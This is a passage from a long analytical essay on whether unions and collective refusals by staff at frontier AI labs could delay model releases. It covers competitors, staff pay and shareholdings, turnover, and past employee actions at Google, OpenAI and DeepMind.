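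The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, while thezvi quotes a colleague who signed but said "I'm not in favor of stopping". The wording was broad enough for both, which helps explain why so many people signed. They could not both sign a pledge to stop work.

UPTE, a union of professional and technical employees, circulated a form at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Those who filled it in promised to vote for a strike, and to take part in it, if management kept refusing their demands. They might not all have kept that promise, but managers could at least learn how many people were thinking of walking out.

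Still, the statement is some progress towards a joint refusal. Its organisers reached staff at several rivals and, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), verified the signatories. Those are two of the tasks a conditional pledge requires, though they are much easier when employers approve. The signatories also included several people who work on pretraining at OpenAI, whose refusal could do real damage. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Someone deciding whether to join a refusal now knows that hundreds of people at other labs share at least some of their worries.

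About a quarter of the first signatories (267) withheld their names. People stay anonymous for many reasons, but this suggests that some staff were nervous about signing even a statement their chief executive had endorsed. Presumably many more would be afraid to sign a pledge to stop work.

### Competitors outside the union

For a short delay, the non-union labs that matter most are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a union covering all three would cover most of the companies customers might switch to within weeks. Covering only two would leave a rival as strong as lab C. The signatures suggest how uneven recruitment might be. An Anthropic employee was about five times as likely to sign as a Google employee, and thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.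 If staff are best organised at the labs that already take the most care, a refusal there could send customers to less careful labs. Anthropic gave that outcome as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

Chinese labs and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days before 3 December a public closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

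Earlier estimates of the gap were longer. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. Kimi's result suggests that the gap has narrowed since then, although the three groups use different tests.

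A model's overall score may not show how good it is at the particular skill staff are worried about. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. By late October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that DeepSeek ranked second in the world on a different cybersecurity test. A lead over outside labs in any particular field may not last.

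Outsiders are about three months behind, so during a short delay they resemble the weak third lab. Customers waiting four weeks for A's next model can keep using its current one, which is still better than anything the outsiders sell. A six-month delay would give the outsiders time to catch up with the current model and perhaps overtake it, so each extra month probably costs more than the last. The true gap may be wider than the public one because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Holding back a release could also slow some outsiders down, because they can train their models on a competitor's outputs. Amodei has called for a crackdown on this practice, known as distillation, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they rely on it.

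Similar reasoning applies to safety. If staff fear that a model will help hackers, a three-month delay gives software companies three months to fix the flaws the model can find, which is useful even if an open-weight model with the same abilities arrives afterwards. Staff can't undo that release by refusing, because anyone with enough chips can run a copy and remove its safeguards. A permanent veto at the American labs would therefore hurt them far more than a delay would, and might protect the public for only a few months longer.

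A union can't solve this by recruiting a few more companies. Gul counts dozens of capable Chinese developers, including some unexpected ones. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month the model was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

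## Small, highly paid and mobile workforces, and what their members want

The three American labs that matter most for a short delay employ perhaps 25,000 people in total. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The July comparison of *Pacing the Frontier* signatures with LinkedIn profiles implies about 10,000 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also implies 5,400 for Anthropic, which is close to the company's own count, so the other two estimates are probably roughly right.

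In 1894 the 24 railroads in the General Managers' Association employed about 221,000 people, and American railways as a whole about 780,000. AI labs differ from those railroads even more in pay and revenue than in headcount. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee at $6.6 million, slightly below Nvidia's. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculates that the company spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026. This is a cost to the company rather than a typical salary, and some very large packages will have raised the average. OpenAI pays on a similar scale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

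| | Chicago railroads, 1894 | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 221,000 at 24 companies | About 5,300 |
| Yearly revenue per employee | About $1,500 | $6.6 million |
| Monthly pay | About $95 for an engineer and $30 for a track labourer, in full-time work | About $107,000 on average, as a cost to the company |
| Shares in the employer | Rarely any | Nearly everyone has some |

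### Few people to organise, and few to buy off

A small workforce is easier to organise. The American Railway Union had about 150,000 members when it voted for the Pullman boycott, whereas 2,651 people would be a majority at Anthropic. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that people in large groups tend to leave the effort to others because one person's contribution hardly changes the result. In a research team of forty, each person's contribution matters and everyone can see who has stopped work. Railway workers at Nickerson, Kansas, went back to work in 1894 because they couldn't check a rumour about another town, whereas researchers who share an office could check a rumour about their colleagues in a few minutes.

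Management can also deal with a small group one person at a time. The Pullman boycott cost the railroads about $5.4 million, or $54 for each of the roughly 100,000 employees who lost wages. If the managers had offered the strikers all of that, each would have received about a month's pay. If 200 researchers demand a delay that would cost a lab $200 million, the lab can offer each of them up to $1 million to drop the demand.

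Anthropic's revenue per employee is $6.6 million a year, or about $18,000 a day. This figure is a poor guide to what the company would lose in a walkout, and so to employees' leverage, because a finished model keeps earning money without most of them.

The labs are also growing so fast that most colleagues are new to each other. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) puts Anthropic's staff at under 1,000 at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its current employees have been there for less than two years. If 600 people had joined a union by then, and all had stayed but nobody else had joined, the union's share of the workforce would have fallen from about 60% to 11%.

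### Savings and unvested shares

Most strikers run out of money before their employer does, but many Anthropic employees could probably go without wages for years. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its employees held about $232 billion in shares and options, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

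The average is misleading because the earliest employees hold so much. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. If so, the median employee has a little over $10 million. These estimates come from models rather than payroll records, and some of the wealth may belong to former employees.

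Such well-paid people could also easily fund an organisation. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point but concedes that they may not think of themselves as workers who need a union. If half of Anthropic's staff paid dues of 1%, they would raise about $34 million a year at the company's average pay.

But staff often don't yet own all of these shares. Technology companies usually grant shares that vest over about four years, so employees earn them in instalments and lose the rest if they leave. Suppose an engineer joined a year ago and her four-year grant is now worth $10 million. She owns $2.5 million of it and would lose the other $7.5 million if the company dismissed her. If she joined a four-week strike and her vesting only paused, she would lose about $190,000. Even a 5% chance of dismissal has an expected cost of $375,000, nearly twice as much,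 so protection against dismissal would be worth more to her than strike pay.

Sceptics of lab unions often argue that few people will risk millions of dollars because a model misbehaved in a test, and they treat this as close to a fatal objection. Supporters reply that a union contract could require a good reason for any dismissal, keep shares vesting during a strike, or replace some of the shares with cash. These protections all seem feasible, but the union would have to negotiate them, and its members would probably first refuse to work before it had won any of them.

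Early employees whose shares have mostly vested have the least to fear. They are also likely to know the systems well, so their refusal could do real damage. But many presumably now manage other people, and they may be close to the founders. Some people also leave despite having unvested shares. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, a year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

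### Shares that depend on the next release

Lab staff who delay a model may also reduce the value of their own savings. Fried describes Anthropic's shares as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to sell at premium prices. Many of its customers pay by usage, without a long commitment, so they can leave quickly if a rival's model is better.

This seems to have happened to some extent in 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Revenue still grew 45% in three months, but the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. At the listing price, a 4% fall would cost employees an average of about $1.8 million each, more than the company's average annual pay. The median employee would lose about $400,000.

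Owning shares can also make employees more careful. An employee with most of her wealth in one company has good reason to fear an accident that would ruin it. Her shares give her much less reason to worry about harm to strangers that is never traced back to the model.

Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. A late Gemini model would hurt Alphabet, but the company also earns money from search, YouTube and cloud computing, so DeepMind employees have less to lose from delaying one model than Anthropic employees do. This may partly explain why the most advanced union drive is at DeepMind, though British law and anger over military contracts probably matter more.

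Anthropic's listing should gradually make its staff's savings less dependent on the next launch. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with $10 million of fully vested shares could have raised $1 million before tax that day. Until the second sale window opens, staff have a strong reason not to frighten investors. Once they have sold and put the money elsewhere, a refusal will put less of their savings at risk. However, anyone who sells shares while secretly planning a strike could be accused of insider trading, so organisers would need to be careful about timing.

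The listing also gave employees a limited formal vote. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), staff other than the founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes on "certain limited matters" and no right to profits. Mowshowitz reads this to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. The vote does not cover releases, and it could even weaken one of the few bodies meant to put the company's mission before its profits, if the founders wanted that and the staff agreed.

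### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and trying to change it, which he called voice. An organisation has more reason to listen to people who could easily leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and those who remain complain less.

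One of Hirschman's main examples was Nigeria's railway, which stayed bad in the 1960s even though lorries were taking its customers. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers didn't force it to improve. The customers most likely to have complained had already switched to lorries.

Researchers at AI labs can leave easily. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. DeepMind's British staff have less freedom. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that some had to wait up to a year, on full pay, before joining a rival. People on work visas are also less mobile.

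Good figures on turnover are scarce. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's IPO may since have changed its retention rate, a possibility Palazzolo raised in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began.

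A threat of mass departure can be very credible, as it was in 2023 when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow their ousted chief executive to Microsoft. The threat is weaker when it comes from staff with safety concerns, because they have fewer places to go. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless probably won't be happier at xAI, and Anthropic's managers know this, but there are several good options for someone who finds Anthropic too slow. Staff's ability to leave easily may therefore put more pressure on a cautious lab to speed up than to slow down.

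When worried researchers change labs, concern about safety can also become unevenly spread. Suppose labs A and B each have 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 would refuse to help with a dangerous release. If 150 of A's 300 move to B because it seems safer, the share willing to refuse falls to 18% at A and rises to 39% at B. The two labs still have 600 such researchers between them, but a refusal would now be weaker at A, where it is more needed.

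Unlike a union confined to A, a union with members at both labs would keep the 150 people who moved to B. This doesn't solve the problem, because they can no longer stop any work at A. They could still tell their former colleagues what B's safeguards look like and support them if they refused.

A strike combines exit and voice. Hirschman said much the same of consumer boycotts, in which customers stop buying for a while and promise to return if the company changes. Staff who strike can withdraw their work without giving up their place in the company, whereas staff who resign can't use the same threat again.

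### Whether to quit or stay and refuse

People worried about AI risk disagree about what a lone employee should do. Some favour resigning because it is simple and anyone can verify it. Former lab staff have also founded research organisations, and outsiders may trust their warnings more once they no longer take a salary. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over his fears about AI, the *Wall Street Journal* covered it. His resignation prompted Evan Hubinger, a leader of the company's alignment research, to say publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. An employee who resigns without a journalist ready to write about it may get far less attention.

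Others say that an employee should stay, refuse the work they object to and make the company decide whether to fire them. Firing someone over a moral objection would look bad to colleagues and investors, and the prospect of that might get management to negotiate. It would also show that the employee was willing to lose their job over the issue.

The main reply is that the lab probably wouldn't fire anyone for objecting. It could move the objector to a harmless job, keep paying them and wait for a mistake that made dismissal look reasonable. People who stay may also talk themselves into tasks they would once have refused, and their presence can make the company look more responsible than it is.

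Resignation seems the better way for a lone employee to inform the public, but a group that wants to delay a release seems better off staying, because people who have left have no more work to withhold. A group is also much harder to sideline. A lab can find a quiet post for one researcher, but if it moves forty pretraining researchers to other work, it loses their work on pretraining, more or less as if they had refused to do it.

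### Do staff want more caution than their managers?

Staff leverage would help safety only if staff used it to ask for caution. One commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* calls this the main crux. Researchers and engineers might want to go faster than their bosses because they enjoy working on new technology or own shares. Another commenter recalls reports of people leaving Google for companies such as OpenAI because Google was too slow and careful.

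The post's author replies that the relevant comparison is between a company that has to bargain with a union and one that doesn't, not between workers and managers. The author thinks the company with a union would probably be more cautious. Unions have a long record of slowing or stopping unsafe work, and the author knows of no union that has pushed for acceleration.

That record is mostly about dangers to the workers themselves. As a commenter points out, unions act much less often on problems like air pollution, which mainly affect other people. The green bans in Sydney show that unions can act on such problems, but the bans are famous partly because they were unusual. Bargaining doesn't by itself make a company cautious, and a union whose members wanted higher bonuses tied to launches could make it less cautious.

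Another forum post, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, contains a similar argument. One commenter thought, from a few conversations with employees at the major labs, that they were less concerned about safety than their managers. The commenter expected AI unions to push for aggressive commercialisation, much as fossil-fuel unions have defended their industry. The reply was that managers have stronger incentives to take risks, because the company keeps most of the gains from a powerful model while everyone shares the danger. Workers, "at least those without stock options", have less to gain from moving fast and may lose their jobs to automation.

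The exception for stock options has become very important because about 96% of Anthropic's employees hold more than $1 million in shares, according to an estimate reported by IANS. The reply therefore hardly applies to them. It applies much better to contractors, who have less influence over the final decision.

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier lab staff on unions, pauses or caution over releases. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* come from volunteers, and the forum comments are personal impressions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) is the nearest substitute, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked in 2023 what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. Most of these researchers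 didn't work at frontier labs, and AI has changed a great deal since. Still, the answers give little reason to assume that researchers as a group would vote for delay.

### What a wider membership would want

An industrial union would include people whose jobs depend on AI in very different ways. The table lists their likely interests. The entries for raters and builders come partly from what those groups have asked for, but the rest is guesswork based on how each group earns money.

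| Group | What they stand to gain or lose | Likely priorities | Likely view of a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Large shareholdings and professional reputation | Influence over how the company uses their work | Divided |
| Product engineers | Shares, and months of work on features for the launch | Workload, pay and in some cases military uses | Divided, perhaps leaning against |
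| Sales staff | Commission and shares | Pay and a strong product to sell | Mostly against |
| Data raters | Hourly wages, usually without shares | Pay, job security and protection from disturbing material | In favour if it brings more paid work |
| Data-centre builders | Steady construction work | More building under union contracts | Indifferent, unless it leads to less building |

Product engineers may be more concerned than their financial interests suggest, since the union drive at DeepMind covers product-focused staff.

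The data raters who grade and rewrite AI answers for Google have already tried to organise, mainly over pay and job security. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes about 1,400 of them at GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Their pay started at $16 an hour, or about $33,000 a year full-time. Anthropic spends more than three times that annual amount on its average employee each month.

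In January 2025, union members used GlobalLogic's chat channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned social use of those channels during working hours. One organiser, Ricardo Levario, complained to Hitachi and lost his job the next working day. Union membership then tripled, but GlobalLogic fired at least two more workers who had spoken up. In April the raters published a letter demanding job security and fairer pay.

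Raters might well support some safety demands. Rachael Sawyer, who filtered out violent and hateful content at GlobalLogic, received a waiver acknowledging that the job could harm her mental health. More human checking before a launch would also mean more paid hours. But a long pause could end raters' contracts, and GlobalLogic had laid off hundreds of people in early 2025. An organiser at the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google might use as many as 12,000 raters at seven to ten contractors. That many raters would outnumber DeepMind's own staff in a union with one vote per member.

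The construction unions have gone further and campaigned for the industry to grow. American spending on private non-residential construction other than data centres was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. One electricians' union in the Washington area has taken on hundreds of apprentices because of data centre construction.

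North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labour agreement for a large OpenAI and Oracle site in Michigan in April. Unions involved in data-centre construction have also lobbied against state and national moratoriums on new sites. This is a fairly clear counterexample to the claim that unions don't push for acceleration.

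Other unions disagree with them. The president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union has called on labour to unite against data-centre construction because of the technology it makes possible. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* suggested that education unions could boycott AI products until the companies met safety demands, but the American Federation of Teachers has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in training teachers to use AI. Its president has said the union doesn't support a national moratorium on data centres.

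Builders have little reason to oppose a short delay to one model. Anthropic has committed to spending $637 billion on computing, according to Fried, including minimum payments it owes however much it uses. Delaying a launch by four weeks wouldn't cancel a building site. Electricians would probably object to a general slowdown but hardly notice a demand for better safeguards.

### How a stronger union can care less about safety

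Suppose 60% of researchers at a lab would vote to stop work until management agreed to a four-week delay, but only 35% of other staff would. A researchers' union would approve the stoppage. A union of 1,000 researchers and 4,000 other staff would reject it, because only 2,000 of its 5,000 members would vote in favour. At these levels of support, the vote would pass only if researchers made up more than 60% of the membership.

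This changes the earlier two-lab example, in which each lab would lose 5 from a joint delay, 12 if researchers refused and 25 if all staff refused. Those figures assumed that staff would carry out the threat. Suppose management sees an 80% chance that a researchers' union would vote to refuse and follow through, but only a 10% chance that a union of all staff would. The researchers' threat is then enough to win the delay, because its expected loss of 9.6 is greater than the loss of 5 from delaying, while the wider union's threat fails because its expected loss is only 2.5.

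The result could go the other way, because raters and cleaners without shares might have views closer to the general public's. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* cites a poll in which 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down. If 60% of the other staff also supported the refusal, the wider union would approve it and do more damage. But poll respondents don't lose wages by saying yes, and raters and builders, the two groups whose unions have made demands, have mostly asked for better jobs and more work.

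A wide union might also give up a safety demand in exchange for money. If its members wanted higher pay for raters and a four-week delay, management could offer the higher pay on condition that the union dropped the delay. A rise of $4 an hour for 12,000 full-time raters would cost about $100 million a year, half of what the delay would cost the invented lab. Most members would probably accept, which would be understandable for raters earning $16 an hour.

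Different voting rules could help. The railway brotherhoods of 1916 were separate unions acting on a joint demand, and an industrial union could likewise let each occupation decide on its own refusals. It might ask its other members only to promise not to do the refusers' work. Sales staff and electricians could agree to that without giving up any pay. The promise would matter most from the engineers and research teams who could replace the refusers, but they own shares too.

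## What AI lab staff have obtained by acting together

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with Google's AI, and Google let the contract lapse. Technology workers still cite this as proof that they can change what their employers do. Like the Maven dispute, most of their later disputes have been about customers, company policy or who runs the company, so these cases are only indirect evidence of whether staff could change a decision about releasing a model.

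### Project Maven and the nine engineers

In 2018, a petition by Google staff asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Just under 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed it. They came from many parts of the company and included dozens of senior engineers. The petition didn't threaten a strike, but about a dozen employees resigned. In June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract after it expired in March 2019. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that ruled out using Google's AI in weapons.

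Google gave up very little money. According to leaked internal emails, the contract was worth $15 million at first, and Google hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in 2018. Google probably had more to lose from a long dispute with engineers whom its rivals were eager to hire.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir took the contract, as Lovely notes, and Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's AI in classified settings. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that the military has used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The protest therefore changed Google's conduct for nearly seven years but had little effect on Maven, because Google's staff had no leverage over Palantir.

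Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. By one account, a senior executive told the engineers that the company would postpone the feature, and by another, they only got it scaled down. Google later built and sold an air-gapped version of its cloud, so the engineers at most delayed it.

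This collective refusal by people in a single occupation got a result without help from the rest of the workforce. The nine were influential engineers, and the feature wasn't yet bringing in revenue. Nine people would find it much harder to hold up a finished model with a launch date.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Three days later most of the staff signed a letter telling the directors to resign and to bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, so the letter had support in nearly every occupation at the company. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted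 to dismiss Altman.

No other group of AI staff has won as much as quickly as OpenAI's did in November 2023, when most of them threatened to quit over the board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Unusually, the directors had no shares to lose. In the letter, staff accused them of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft together, OpenAI would have collapsed and the work would have continued outside the directors' control, so holding out offered them almost nothing, even by their own standards. An employee later told *Business Insider* that nobody had really wanted to work at Microsoft, but the board had no safe way to find that out.

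Many people remember the episode as the staff defeating a cautious board, and some evidence supports that view. Helen Toner, one of the directors, had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, and Altman had objected to it. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development.

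OpenAI's board doesn't seem to have been trying to stop a release, but it was the body with the formal power to overrule management on safety grounds, and the staff removed most of its members. Their reasons were probably mixed. Some admired Altman, and the board had refused to explain itself properly. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

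OpenAI did postpone one launch, moving the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, from November to January. Nobody had asked for the delay, and the company told developers that unexpected events had kept it busy.

Seven months later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked labs to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The 13 signatures are not quite comparable with the 700 on the 2023 letter, since *A Right to Warn* apparently wasn't meant to sign up a whole company. The 2023 letter is good evidence that a nearly unanimous workforce can reverse a decision made at the top of a lab, but it gives little reason to think staff would do so for the sake of caution.

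### The 2026 letters on military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until a Friday evening to accept "all lawful use" of its models. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a joint letter that year opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Staff at the two companies acted together, but only by making a statement. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company said the deal protected the same red lines Anthropic had insisted on, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

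Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried a more targeted approach after deciding that sit-ins, strikes and even a mass resignation of engineers wouldn't work (Turner 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten people who were hard to replace, or even to one if that person was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini models.

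Turner posted messages about the Pentagon's demands in a staff discussion channel and privately approached colleagues who responded with a heart. About 250 people at DeepMind and in Google's research division signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff.

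In late April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Google signed its Pentagon deal within days, on terms that Turner considered weaker than OpenAI's. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Pentagon named Google on 1 May as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks. Turner resigned, and the departure was public by mid-July.

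The campaign didn't test Turner's idea that a few stars have most of the leverage, though the idea may well be right. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't think Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal. Outsiders can't check Turner's account because the conversations were private. A plan that relies on one irreplaceable person fails if that person won't threaten to leave.

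The 600 employees who wrote to Pichai were about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, which is now roughly 190,000, compared with nearly 5% for the Maven protest in 2018. Staff interviewed for *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Google had also fired 50 employees in 2024 for protesting against a contract with the Israeli government.

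Refusing military work had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could drop Maven and lose little beyond that contract. By 2026 the Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic for refusing similar terms, and several rivals were willing to sign. The staff do not seem to have threatened to stop work in any of the letters, so they had nothing comparable to offset that risk. If the 600 signers had made such a threat, they might have had more influence than the earlier 4,000.

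### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff then tried to get a permanent say. Some had been organising since February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge. By early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would require the company to bargain with their union. The union dates the vote to May, but Carroll (2026), in *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*, dates it to April. Only existing union members took part, although headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. The CWU did not say how many people voted.

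The members want Google to end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries, restore the weapons pledge, create an ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. None of these demands concerns the release of a particular model. But one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union could win staff a say in ethics reviews or deployments, or even a seat on Alphabet's board. That would give staff a formal role in decisions that the labs' current procedures exclude them from.

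Google turned down voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a DeepMind spokesperson describing the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", which includes none of the issues the members had campaigned on.

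The talks went badly. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said that management had handed the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. DeepMind maintains that it acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Nobody has reported that any of the "research strikes" staff discussed in the spring took place, though a slowdown kept secret would be hard for reporters to detect.

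On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Organisers emailed all UK staff the same day, saying they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". In November 2025 the committee published its decisions on an earlier application by the same two unions involving Google UK, according to its *CAC Outcome* (2025).

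Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. The CWU's press release, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), refers to "over 1,000 workers" at the London offices. WIRED, which saw the November application, reported roughly 1,000, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 both for the office and for the staff the union would negotiate for. These figures are compatible if the proposed bargaining unit is somewhat over 1,000, or if about 1,200 people work in London and some are outside the unit. "About 1,000" is the better figure for the unit because it roughly matches both the union's release and WIRED's report on the application. The committee's decision should eventually settle the number.

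As of 1 December the staff had not voted. Organisers expect a ballot in the coming months and hope more than half of those eligible will take part. Employees who support the union told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" about opposing it, and that the company worries so much about attrition that it has made no layoffs in years. They also said DeepMind had initially argued that unions were undemocratic. These are the impressions of organisers, who have reason to sound confident because they are trying to win a ballot.

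According to Stan (2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*), Google has let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. A new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces, so this is hardly a concession to staff pressure.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime gag

DeepMind staff's most concrete gain so far came from a campaign about employment contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, had supported the union and signed the April letter to Pichai. She stopped working after Google announced its Pentagon deal, taking sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October.

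In an interview for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori explained her objection to building technology that makes it easier to escalate a war. She also published the lifetime non-disparagement clause in her contract. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she said that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but that the risk of a lawsuit was different.

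About two weeks after the employee resigned, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. Google also changed the terms for new hires. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that researchers still wanted the older contracts rewritten, and by December the company was considering this.

OpenAI made a similar concession in May 2024. Vox had reported that former employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and within a week OpenAI was releasing them from those terms. In both cases the company gave up a right it could hardly have used without embarrassing itself. Even so, former staff who can criticise a lab freely may make some future release harder to defend.

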